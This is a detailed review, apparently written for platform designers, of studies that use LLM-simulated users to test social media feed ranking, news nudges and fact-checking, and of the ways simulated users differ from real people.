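*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) also tested chronological feeds, but on real users. During the 2020 US election, consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, which matters to a designer and which Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users couldn't do. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, didn't change significantly.

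Another experiment from the same collaboration with Meta reduced the number of reshared posts in people's feeds. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, this didn't change political attitudes either.

Changing the feed seems to achieve little in these experiments, but this is weak support for Larooij and Törnberg because the experiments measured attitudes and behaviour, not how a follower network grows. Like the browser-extension trials, they also altered the feeds of only a sample of users, so the distribution of followers across the platform could hardly change.

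Reranking has had more success with attitudes. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds on X, it changed how those people felt about the other party within ten days. A change to the feed can evidently affect readers even if it doesn't change the network. That experiment didn't measure network growth either, and ten days would have been a short time to see any.

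An audit of real Twitter feeds, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that ranking by engagement showed people more partisan posts, and more hostility towards the other side, than chronological order did. In the simulation, by contrast, chronological order strengthened the position of extreme users. Both findings can be true, because the audit measured what readers saw and the simulation measured who gained followers and reposts. The audit is the better guide for a designer who wants to know what readers would see.

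The closest real test of the loop is an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study, and the researchers recorded which accounts 2,387 of them followed at the end.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 8.0% of those who stayed on it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm. Among people who had been using the algorithm, about 10% followed such an account whether or not they switched to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm introduces people to accounts, which they keep following after it is turned off. They think this helps explain why turning the algorithm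 off did so little on Facebook and Instagram. They caution that people had chosen their original feed, so those who started on the chronological feed may differ from those who started on the algorithm in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

This supports half of Larooij and Törnberg's account, since what people see does shape whom they follow, and the resulting network outlasts the feed that produced it. But the algorithm also measurably shaped that network, which weakens the other half of their account and makes it hard to treat ranking as a minor detail of the architecture.

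The best time to choose a feed may be before launch. The people in all these experiments already had networks when the researchers changed their feeds, whereas the simulated network formed under each design, as a new forum's would. The founder of the repair forum could easily test the simulation's clearest result by opening with a chronological feed, adding recommendations later, and calculating the Gini coefficient of follower counts before and after the change.

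## How competing changes are ranked and checked against a field experiment

Suppose the founder of the home-repair forum wants more members to engage with posts about safety. She could show more of these posts, put a well-known electrician's name on them, or move them to the top of the feed. She has time to try only one change and wants a simulation to pick it. Larooij and Törnberg compared six changes in simulation but didn't check the effects against an experiment on people. A team led by Lucen Li has since ranked four changes to a news feed and checked two of them against a field experiment on YouTube. The team used OASIS, free software that other researchers can adapt to their own questions.

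### A simulator for many platforms

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that can imitate either X or Reddit. A database stores the users, posts, comments, likes and follows. A recommender picks posts for each user, and a language model reads them and chooses among 21 actions, such as reposting, muting someone, searching and doing nothing. The software then updates the database, so one user's action can change what the next user sees.

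The X version combines posts from accounts the user follows, ranked by likes, with strangers' posts that match the user's interests. The Reddit version uses a ranking formula that Reddit has disclosed. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it is

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + *t* / 45,000

where *t* is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date. Ten times as many net votes add 1 to the score, and so does being 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) newer. A post with 100 net votes therefore ties with one that has 10 net votes and is 12.5 hours newer. A founder who wants good answers to stay visible for longer can raise the 45,000 and run the simulation again.

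The clock moves in three-minute steps. Each user has a probability of being active for each hour of the day, which researchers can take from a real person's posting history.

OASIS can simulate up to a million users, though *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that large simulations must trade off the number of users against the accuracy of each one. The largest run took up to a week on 24 powerful graphics processors and covered 60 steps, or three hours of simulated time. Ordinary users had a 1% chance of being active at each step, so about 55% of them (0.99⁶⁰) were never active.

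To check the simulator, Yang and colleagues recreated the spread of 198 real Twitter posts, each among 100 to 700 users. The simulated users had the real users' profiles, earlier posts and follows. The error was about 30%. On average, about the right number of simulated users spread a post, but the chains of reposts were too short. They warn that these averages can hide errors, because a post that spreads too far in the simulation can cancel out one that doesn't spread far enough.

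OASIS also repeated an experiment on people in which each comment started with one like, one dislike or neither. Comments that started with a like received similar scores from simulated users and from people. People tended to offset an initial dislike with extra likes, whereas simulated users followed it with more dislikes. A founder who used OASIS to decide whether the forum should have a dislike button would probably overestimate the button's harm.

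These comparisons test only whether the simulator reproduces patterns from existing platforms. A designer needs to know whether a change to the platform affects simulated users the same way it affects people.

### Four ways to increase engagement with news

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to simulate 15,000 users, each with a name, age, gender and level of education. At each of 20 steps, a user received a new feed of 40 real tweets and could like, comment on or repost any of them, or follow their authors. The tweets came from a pool of 467,312, including 32,039 from 35 reputable news outlets such as Reuters. The software gave the tweets random dates and put the newest first, so their order was random.

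The team left out much of the social interaction in OASIS. Users couldn't write posts, and nothing they did affected what anyone saw later. Because thousands of users read independently, chance is a much smaller problem than in Larooij and Törnberg's five runs, but the study can't show how users and the feed influence each other.

Li and colleagues randomly assigned each user to one of five conditions. In the table, each like, comment, repost or follow counts as one engagement. The predictions come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, gender and education.

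| Condition | Change to each feed | Average news posts per feed | Predicted news engagements per step | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.5 | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two added posts | Two news posts replace random posts | 2.5 | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Celebrity source | Two news posts are added and appear to come from celebrities | 2.5 | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four added posts | Four news posts replace random posts | 4.5 | 0.363 | 12.0% |
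| Two posts moved to the top | Two news posts are added and put in first and third place | 2.5 | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Two news posts at the top got about seven times as much engagement as the same two posts in random places, and more than four times as much as four posts in random places. Four added posts came second by count, only 0.016 engagements per step ahead of the celebrity source, which came second by share. That difference in count is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but this only means that repeating the same simulation would probably give the same order.

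The celebrity result is hard to interpret. Putting a name such as Rihanna or LeBron James on a news post hardly changed the number of likes, but it nearly tripled reposts and increased follows about fivefold. A user who follows an account with Rihanna's name on it isn't necessarily interested in news. The simulated users' instructions also mentioned that they might see posts from celebrities, which could have drawn their attention to the names. On a real platform, the celebrities would have to agree to post the news.

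### The check against people

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran the field experiment, reported in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. Regular YouTube users installed a browser extension for four weeks. In the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos for one group every ten minutes in a tab they couldn't see. These videos were added to their viewing history, and YouTube began recommending more news to them. The analysis covered 1,188 people, including a control group and a third group that got a different treatment.

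YouTube users and simulated users received different amounts of extra news, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by its dose. The dose is the increase in news as a share of what users were shown. The effect is the increase in news as a share of what YouTube users watched or simulated users engaged with. Both are percentage-point differences from the control group.

| | Dose | Effect | Effect divided by dose |
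|---|---|---|---|
| Two added posts, simulated | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Four added posts, simulated | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |
| YouTube experiment | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |

In both studies, when users were shown more news, their attention to news rose by somewhat more than the amount shown did. Li and colleagues describe the ratios as closely aligned, but this is a weak test, because a simulated user that chose posts at random would score 1.00. If news rises from 1% to 6% of the feed, it also rises from 1% to 6% of that user's choices.

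The result for four added posts, 1.11, is closer to this random user's result than to that of the people on YouTube. It is also the fairer comparison, because its dose is closer to YouTube's. Going from two added posts to four raised the dose by 4.93 points and the effect by 4.43, a ratio of only 0.90.

The YouTube ratio also depends on how the dose is calculated. In the published averages, news made up 16.42% of recommendations in the treated group and 7.69% in the control group, so the dose is 8.73 percentage points and the ratio is 1.87. Li and colleagues recalculated the dose from the raw data so that it covered the same people and period as the effect. This choice is reasonable, but the simulation would have looked much less accurate without it.

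Even among people, the ratio didn't stay constant. After the extension stopped playing news videos, news still made up 19.02% of the treated group's recommendations in the fourth week, but its share of the videos they watched fell from 18.67% to 8.71%. The same supply of news evidently had a much smaller effect a week later, and a 20-step simulation has no equivalent of this change.

The two studies also measured different behaviour on different platforms. Many people watch the news without liking it or commenting on it, so a change could increase viewing on YouTube but do little for engagement on X. The direction was still the same, which is encouraging.

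The most important limitation for a designer is that the check covers only the added posts. Li and colleagues knew of no comparable experiment on people for the celebrity source or for moving news to the top, so they have checked the direction of one kind of change but not the ranking of the different kinds.

The YouTube experiment would have allowed a small test of ranking. Its third group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no detectable effect on what people watched. Li and colleagues could have shown the same banner to simulated users to see whether the simulation also ranked it below extra news. A simulator isn't much help in choosing between changes if it can't identify one that fails with people. Language models learn to follow instructions, so the banner might well have changed what the simulated users watched.

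Two of the five researchers had also worked on the YouTube experiment, so the team knew the human result before it ran the simulation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it would be a stronger test to make the predictions before running the experiment on people.

### Why the winning change is the least certain

Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *Nudges for news recommenders*, found that prominent placement led people to select, engage with and remember more environmental news. Moving news up would therefore probably help on a real platform too, but it is unclear how much it would help and whether it would still beat the other changes.

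In the control condition, 70% of all engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. Simulated users engaged with 85% of the posts in first place, but with only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. The topic of the top post hardly mattered. Ordinary posts in first place received 0.99 actions each, compared with 1.04 for news that landed there by chance and 1.15 for news that the researchers had moved there. So the simulated users apparently engaged with the news mainly because it was at the top.

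Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured how much a post's position in a feed affects whether people choose it. They showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of a feed of ten popular posts and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from first place to a place between sixth and tenth reduced its odds of being picked by about 40%. Only 27 participants named position as a reason for their choices.

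In Li and colleagues' control condition, the odds of engagement fell by about 99.9% between first place and eleventh or lower. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 85% is odds of 5.7 and 0.7% is odds of 0.007. The comparison with Chan and colleagues' study is rough, but the gap is large enough to matter. Chan and colleagues' participants could see all ten posts and had to choose at least one, whereas many people on a phone would never scroll to the thirtieth post.

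The cause is probably different as well. A person reads a feed from the top and stops when they get bored or run out of time. GPT-4o mini received all 40 posts in one long prompt and returned all its decisions together. Language models often make more use of some parts of a long prompt than others, and here the start had by far the most influence. Moving news to the top of the feed also moved it to the start of the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feed position from the effect of prompt position.

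Designers can't correct for this by shrinking every position effect, because the bias varies. In a song-choice task in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most of the models favoured early positions less than people did. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position influenced simulated users more when they had a raw history of past choices than when they had a structured profile of their tastes. Li and colleagues' users had no stated tastes. A profile such as "34-year-old man with a master's degree" gives the model no obvious reason to choose the thirtieth tweet over the first, so it may have relied on the tweets' order.

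### Separating feed rank from prompt order

Li and colleagues say that future simulations need to separate a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt, and should then be checked on people. To separate the two, researchers could label each post with its rank, for example "post 1 of 40", and list the posts in a different order in the prompt. They would then compare four cases. The numbers below are invented and show news engagements per step.

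| | News early in the prompt | News late in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| News ranked at the top of the feed | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| News ranked far down the feed | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The effect of rank is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, which is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.1. The effect of prompt order is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column, which is 1.55 − 0.25 = 1.3. With these numbers, nearly all the benefit of moving news to the top would come from the model's sensitivity to prompt order. If the 0.3 and the 1.5 were swapped, nearly all of it would come from rank.

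*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated feed that slightly reshuffles the ranking for each user so that they don't all crowd around the same post. But if the prompt lists posts in that order, each user's top-ranked post still comes first, so the reshuffling doesn't separate a post's rank from its position in the prompt.

The labels are a little artificial, since people experience rank by scrolling, not by reading a label on each post. A more realistic version would show a simulated user three posts at a time and let it decide after each screen whether to continue. Posts further down would then get less attention because some users would have stopped scrolling, as real people do. The researchers would need real data on how far people scroll, because the simulated users might otherwise read all 40 posts every time.

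Researchers could also run an easy check against existing human results by giving simulated users the feeds from Chan and colleagues' experiment and seeing whether the odds fall by about 40%. The experiment used only 50 feeds, made by rotating each of five sets of ten posts through ten orders, so that every post appeared in every place with the same neighbours. Most of the posts were images or videos, so the simulated users would need either a model that can process images and video or good descriptions of the posts.

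The doubt about position matters less for the founder of the repair forum, because moving a safety post to the top takes almost no effort and is easy to undo. A news platform should wait for better evidence if the same change would mean giving up its most valuable advertising space.

### One model and the users who never acted

All the simulated users ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the ranking might not hold for other models. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), another study of simulated feeds, recommends repeating such tests with different model families to find out which results are general. The obvious result to repeat first from Li and colleagues' study is the one for moving posts to the top, since position bias varies between models.

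Li and colleagues also removed every simulated user who took no action in any of the 20 steps, which reduced the 15,000 users to 13,835. They did this after assigning users to conditions, and it left 2,447 users in the control group and between 2,827 and 2,878 in each of the other conditions. If each condition started with about 3,000, the control group lost about 18% of its users and the others lost 4% to 6%.

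Random assignment makes groups comparable, but removing users because of what they did afterwards can undo this. Here the removal probably made the effects look smaller, because it excluded more inactive users from the control group than from the others. If the removed users were counted as having zero engagements, the control figure would fall from 0.027 to roughly 0.022, and the figure for posts at the top would fall from 1.618 to about 1.55. The order of the conditions would stay the same.

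It is still hard to see how adding two news posts in random places could reduce the share of simulated users who never act from 18% to about 5%. The two posts change only 5% of a feed, and most of the random places are so far down that simulated users almost never engaged with posts there. A designer who sees this kind of gap should check that the software ran all the conditions in the same way. Users who read but never act are also common on real platforms, and a simulation that leaves them out will overstate how much activity a design produces.

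### Ranking ways to check facts

In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of dealing with false news and repeated the comparison with three models. Their simulated platform started with 50 users and ran for 40 steps, and one news post in ten was false. In the first version, nobody checked facts. In the second, users could attach notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes, as on X. In the third, an independent fact-checker, also a language model, reviewed a few posts at each step and removed those it was confident were false. The fourth combined the notes with the fact-checker.

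Liu and colleagues conclude that fact-checking suppresses false news and increases engagement with true news, and that the independent checker helps the platform most. Their counts are less clear. The table shows total likes, comments and shares on false posts, with the percentage of all engagement in brackets.

| Fact-checking | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 (2.3%) | 12 (3.4%) | 38 (3.3%) |
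| Users' notes | 125 (1.3%) | 35 (3.0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Independent checker | 736 (4.8%) | 374 (5.1%) | 349 (2.5%) |
| Both | 395 (2.9%) | 249 (3.4%) | 12 (0.1%) |

With all three models, false posts got far more engagement with an independent checker than with no fact-checking. The checker looks best only because engagement with true posts rose by an even larger number. Users' notes did best with every model when judged by the share of engagement that went to false posts, though with GPT-4o the improvement was about five engagements. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as success before looking at the ranking.

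The increase in engagement also seems to have little to do with catching false news. With Claude, the independent checker identified none of the false posts, yet engagement with true posts rose from 1,120 to 13,508. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulated users hold back when they are unsure whether a post is true. The simulated users may have become less cautious because their instructions changed along with the fact-checking, but it is hard to believe that real people would become twelve times as active because a platform added a fact-checker that identified no false posts.

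*MOSAIC* does include a comparison with people. Liu and colleagues surveyed 204 people, created a simulated user from each person's answers, and showed both groups the same 30 posts. The average numbers of likes and comments per post didn't differ significantly, but people shared slightly more. This is some evidence that the simulated users were about as active as people, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups behave alike. The comparison involved no fact-checking, so it can't support the ranking.

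Earlier research found that false news spreads faster than true news among people, but in *MOSAIC* it didn't, even without fact-checking. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because developers train commercial models to be helpful and safe. In the million-user run of OASIS, which used a different model, posts resembling false stories outnumbered posts resembling the true versions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the OASIS count was based on similar wording, not shares. If simulated users rarely share false news, a simulation can't show which kind of fact-checking would best stop people from sharing it.

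## How simulated users differ from people

A difference between simulated users and people can hide a design problem, or produce one that people would never cause.

Chirper.ai, a network similar to X, allows a comparison on a large scale because language models run all its accounts. A person writes a short description of an account, and the software then invents a life story for it and lets it post, comment and follow others. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, compared 65,856 of these accounts, which had written 7.8 million posts and comments, with users of Mastodon's largest server, most of whom are people. The Mastodon data contain 16.1 million posts from 2024. (Zhu and colleagues put the number of Mastodon users at over 117,000 in their summary and at 177,355 in their description of the data.)

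| Measure | Chirper.ai | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, among posts of up to 80 tokens (word pieces) | 42 tokens | 30 tokens (people only) |
| Posts and comments with emojis | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts and comments that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Average share of an account's posts that reveal something personal | 42% | 23% (people only) |
| Accounts in the largest group whose members can all reach one another through follows | 76.4% | 26.2% |
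| Clustering coefficient | 0.095 | 0.149 |

### Mentions and personal details

The simulated users mentioned others far more often than people did. This gap may partly reflect the mix of texts, because about 81% of the Chirper.ai texts are comments, and people also tend to mention one another when they reply.

Simulated users sometimes mention accounts that don't exist. Zhu and colleagues checked 232,858 mentions of accounts outside their collection and found that 99.83% of those accounts didn't exist. Their summary applies this figure to all mentions, but about 2.4 million texts contained at least one mention, so the false ones probably make up less than 10% of the total. A designer testing notifications on such users would still see a fault that real members seldom cause. The software can prevent it by rejecting names that don't exist.

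Simulated users also revealed more about themselves than people did, often using details from their descriptions. On a simulated repair forum, Rosa might mention in every thread that she is an electrician, and the founder might worry too much about members giving away personal details. But age came up less often, in 0.5% of the posts on Chirper.ai compared with 3.5% of the posts by people on Mastodon, so a designer checking whether children would give away their ages would see too few cases.

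### Abuse without pile-ons

Chirper.ai, which runs on open-source models, shows that simulated users aren't always too polite. Software classed 1.5% of its posts and comments as harassment, nearly four times the rate for Mastodon's bots. Accounts with inoffensive descriptions wrote 44% of the harassing posts and comments, so a designer can't set the amount of abuse just by deciding how many personas are trolls.

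Simulated users on Chirper.ai reacted less realistically to abuse. Earlier studies found that abusive language draws people into a conversation, but abusive posts on Chirper.ai got only 0.7% more comments than other posts, and harassing posts got 15% fewer. People may have prompted some of those extra comments, because those who create accounts can tell them to comment on particular posts. A designer who tested a platform on such users would probably miss pile-ons.

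Abuse among the simulated users spread by imitation. On average, 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were abusive too, compared with 2.0% under other posts, and they tended to resemble the post they answered. This is to be expected from a model that continues the text in its prompt. If the founder of the repair forum hides abusive posts and the abuse stops, it may be only because the model has no abuse left to copy. Real members who have already read an insult may continue the quarrel after it is hidden.

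### A network that can do without its regulars

The clustering coefficient measures how often two accounts connected to the same account are also connected to each other. It was 0.149 on Mastodon and 0.095 on Chirper.ai, although Mastodon's users were split into more separate groups. When Zhu and colleagues removed the most central 5% of accounts from each network, the coefficient fell to 0.001 on Mastodon but only to 0.060 on Chirper.ai.

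If Rosa and a few other regulars left a real repair forum, the groups around them might break up. A network like Chirper.ai's would hardly change after such a loss, so the founder wouldn't see how much the forum depended on its regulars. The founder might also overlook newcomers stuck in a part of the forum that nobody else visits.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers sampled accounts. They found many of the Chirper.ai accounts by following links from other accounts, which favours well-connected ones, but took the Mastodon accounts from a public timeline.

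### Imitating particular people

A simulation could match a platform's averages even if none of its simulated users resembled a real person. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) tested imitation directly. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, some of an X user's earlier replies and asked it to answer a new post as that user. They then compared its answer with what the user had actually written.

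BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the real replies, the model's simulated replies scored 0.019 in English and 0.005 in German. Low scores are partly unavoidable because anyone could answer a post in many ways. Offensiveness is a more useful comparison for a designer, and the offensiveness of the simulated replies correlated only weakly with that of the real ones, at 0.38 in English and 0.14 in German. A designer using this model would often be wrong about which posts provoke rude replies.

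Münker and colleagues also trained separate software to predict whether a user would reply at all. In English, it was right 97.8% of the time, both for posts that the user had answered and for posts that the user hadn't. This sounds nearly perfect, but half of the posts in the test had a reply, and on a real platform people pass over most of what they see. Suppose someone answers one post in 100. The software would correctly predict that reply 97.8% of the time, but it would also predict replies to 2.2% of the other 99 posts. The expected number of replies is

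0.978 + 0.022 × 99 ≈ 3.2

so the simulated user would reply about three times as often as the real one. The German version wrongly predicted a reply to 37% of unanswered posts, which would give about 37 replies instead of one. A designer can correct for this by making the software more reluctant to predict a reply, but only with a good estimate of how often people really reply. Otherwise the forum will look livelier than it will be, and the founder will miss the problem of questions that nobody answers.

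Simulated users also differ from people in writing style. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues trained software to distinguish model-written replies from human ones on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They tested nine downloadable models, most of them small. With a standard persona prompt, the software identified at least 85% of texts correctly for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Toxicity was among the features that best separated the two kinds of text on all three platforms, and emotional language also differed.

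General detectors that Zhu and colleagues tried on Chirper.ai did much worse. Given one text from Chirper.ai and one by a person, the best detector rated the Chirper.ai text as more machine-like only 67% of the time. Simulated posts can evidently pass a general check and still differ consistently from human ones. An abuse filter tested only on simulated insults may therefore miss many real ones.

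### Too few unusual members

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with a human baseline, and all 14 checked whether the average was right. Only nine checked the variation, and seven of those found less variation in the simulation than among people. One of the other two didn't compare its variation directly with real data.

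Simulated users give rarer responses less often than people do, a pattern Wu and colleagues call the "average persona". They attribute it to training, which rewards a model for predicting what people most often write. In one game, each player picks a number and tries to hit two-thirds of the group's average. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people, 33, 50 and 66, but picked the numbers in between much less often.

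Rare responses may be the important ones for a designer. Suppose each member of a forum can tolerate a certain amount of rudeness, on a scale from 0 to 100, and leaves after reading a post that exceeds it. In this invented example, the limits follow a bell curve with an average of 50 among both people and simulated users, but the standard deviation is 20 among people and 8 among simulated users. A mildly rude post that scores 20 would drive away about 1,300 of 20,000 people, but only two of 20,000 simulated users. A designer who relied on the simulation would conclude that mild rudeness is harmless, even though the simulated users' average limit is correct.

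The studies in the review mostly used older models, but Yu and colleagues got repetitive threads from 2026 models too. Besides the thread about monitors, they describe one about trouble signing in to a streaming service. In the real thread, someone explains a loophole for using their parents' account from an hour away, and someone else complains that such people push up the price. The simulated users mostly repeat that the app is being weird. A company planning a support forum would learn from the real thread, but not from the simulated one, that it needs a policy on advice for getting around its rules.

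### Drifting towards agreement

Barolo reports that aligned models in simulated social media often move towards consensus where real platforms have lasting conflict. Tests on recent models show that this tendency varies a lot. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten simulated users discuss government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each user had a one-sentence persona and a starting opinion, and all ten ran on the same model. After each round, the users answered six questions, and the researchers converted their answers into a position from −1 (against subsidies) to 1 (in favour).

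At the start, the standard deviation of the positions was 0.47. The researchers ran each discussion five times, and also had the simulated users answer the questions 20 times without any discussion.

| Model | Spread after discussion | Spread without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |

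Most of the disagreement among users simulated with Claude Opus 5 disappeared, even though none of them had heard another's opinion. If a founder tested a new moderation rule with this model and a quarrel died down, it might have died down without the rule, or even without a conversation. Users simulated with GPT-4.1 moved further apart, also without hearing each other's opinions.

When personas had firmer opinions, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash users stayed in two separate camps throughout the discussion, but four in ten of the Claude Opus 5 users changed sides. None of the Claude users did so when there was no discussion. When the researchers instead gave the original users group labels and told them what each group thought, the spread for GPT-4.1 rose from 0.47 to 0.58. A designer could therefore find that a feature that displays group membership polarises users with one model but not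 with another. The models ranked in much the same order when the topic was a four-day week.

No people took part in these discussions, so the results don't show which model behaves most like a human group. People persuade one another, so a model that never changes its mind would also be unrealistic. But the problem doesn't seem to be going away in newer models. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the majority more strictly and was less stubborn.

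*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found fewer words of disagreement and negation in simulated conversations than in human ones. But when Yu and colleagues ran the simulator OASIS with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their tests detected no difference from Reddit in the rate of explicit disagreement for five of eight topics. None of the OASIS comments replied to another comment, while 46% of the Reddit comments did, so the simulated users disagreed only with the original post. A founder could learn from such a simulation that a post is controversial, but wouldn't see the arguments between members that a moderator has to deal with.

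Simulated users' tendency to agree can also affect real people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports on a game in which groups had to settle on shared descriptions. Consensus was 8% stronger when one member in eight was an AI agent than when all were human. When agents formed a large share of the group, the people adapted to the agents' language. If a founder adds a few simulated members to a trial with human volunteers so that the forum isn't empty, the volunteers could therefore seem more harmonious than they would be on their own.

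Simulated users may agree with each other in a discussion without learning a community's customs. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* covers a study of Moltbook, a live network for AI agents, with about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from nearly 39,000 accounts. The researchers looked for changes in the agents' behaviour from sustained contact with each other, and found the network "socially hollow". The data are messy because people could post under the agents' names. If the result holds, though, simulated newcomers may not pick up the curt tone of a forum's regulars, and the founder would miss one way a friendly forum goes bad.

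### What the software leaves out

Some differences remain however well a model imitates people, because the simulation leaves out the causes of some human behaviour. The size of each difference below is unknown.

Simulated users don't get bored, so the model processes all of a 2,000-word guide for new members, even though many people would close it after the first paragraph. A simulation that asks every member for a comment also leaves out people who read without posting. To simulate boredom and silent reading, the designer has to limit each member's attention and let most visits end without a post.

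Simulated users also have no money at stake. A simulated plumber can write an advert but earns nothing from it. If the founder bans links to shops, a real plumber who makes £200 from each customer has a reason to try private messages, a phone number in a photo, or a second account that asks for recommendations. The simulated plumber may stop advertising. Li and Tao point out that a simulation built only on conversation has to represent a change in incentives as an extra instruction in the prompt, so the effect depends on how the model responds to the wording. One way to build in the motive is to reward bots for succeeding, as Facebook did when its scammer bots found targets.

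Members of a real forum may also be neighbours, colleagues or former partners. Their quarrels can begin elsewhere, and a blocked member can ask a friend to pass on a message. A simulated platform has no offline world unless the designer writes one, so a block button will seem to end contact completely. Relying on that result would be a serious mistake on a platform where stalking is a danger.

Organised attackers are harder still to simulate. They share notes in a private chat, learn which words the filter catches, and return with new accounts when moderators ban the old ones. A troll persona in a single thread does none of this. The designer could give a team of simulated attackers a shared memory, let them see which of their posts survive, and allow them hundreds of attempts. This would test the defences much better than a crowd of separate trolls, though the team would still try only tactics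 the model can generate and does not refuse to use.

A model can use news searches to learn about events since its training, but slang is harder to learn this way because a search may find a new word without showing how people use it. If teenagers have started using a harmless emoji as an insult since the model was trained, simulated teenagers won't use it that way, and a filter that misses the insult will appear to work.

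### Whose voices are missing

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues note in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2026) that Western and English-speaking cultures are heavily overrepresented in training data. They also warn that a varied set of personas doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. Barolo adds that aligned models lean left politically and flatten differences within identity groups.

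The German results from Münker and colleagues may be an example of the language problem. But they had only 185,000 German replies from X, compared with 17.8 million English ones, so the smaller German dataset could explain much of the gap. German is also one of the better-represented languages, so a founder planning a forum in a smaller language should expect more trouble.

People can be missing from a model's training data for reasons other than language. Those who read without posting leave little text, and so do those who left a platform after being harassed. More of the training text therefore comes from people who could put up with the harassment. Simulated users built on it could make a design look safer than it is for the people it is most likely to drive away.

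Giving the model a persona doesn't reliably restore the missing groups. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) built personas from US participants in the World Values Survey. Each persona contained up to eight facts, such as age, education, income, religion and ethnic group. Two models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, answered 31 of the survey's questions with and without the personas, and the researchers compared more than 70,000 of these answers with the participants' own.

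The personas did not clearly improve the answers overall and often made them worse. Most questions changed little, and most of the distortion was in a few questions and in the underrepresented groups. Both models are small, so a larger one might do better, and each answered every question only once per persona. Still, a designer who adds a few members of a minority to a simulation may get a less accurate picture of that minority than of everyone else, and the average across all members won't show the difference.

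### What helps, and by how much

Münker and colleagues got their best results by tuning the model, which means training it further on real posts and replies from X. The table compares the tuned model's replies with those produced by prompting alone.

| Measure | English, prompt only | English, tuned | German, prompt only | German, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.019 | 0.239 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
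| Correlation with the real reply's offensiveness | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Length relative to the real reply | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.96 | 0.79 |

The English improvement is large. The German gains in the first two rows are smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so they could be due to chance. Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should simulate only the setting in which they tuned and checked the model. This advice is hard to follow for the founder of a new forum, who would have to tune the model on another community's posts. The writers of those posts haven't agreed to have a model imitate them, which is one reason Münker and colleagues kept their data and tuned models private.

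Pagan and colleagues had less success with tuning, which, like persona descriptions, failed to make replies more human-like and sometimes made them easier to detect. Examples of a user's style and relevant background material helped modestly. Even after their best efforts, the detector was right 70% to 80% of the time. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a tuned model can come closer to what a person said and still have its own writing patterns. When Pagan and colleagues generated 20 replies and kept the one that was hardest to detect, its meaning was further from that of the real reply. A designer therefore has to choose between matching meaning, which matters more for finding out what members will argue about, and matching style, which matters more for testing a filter.

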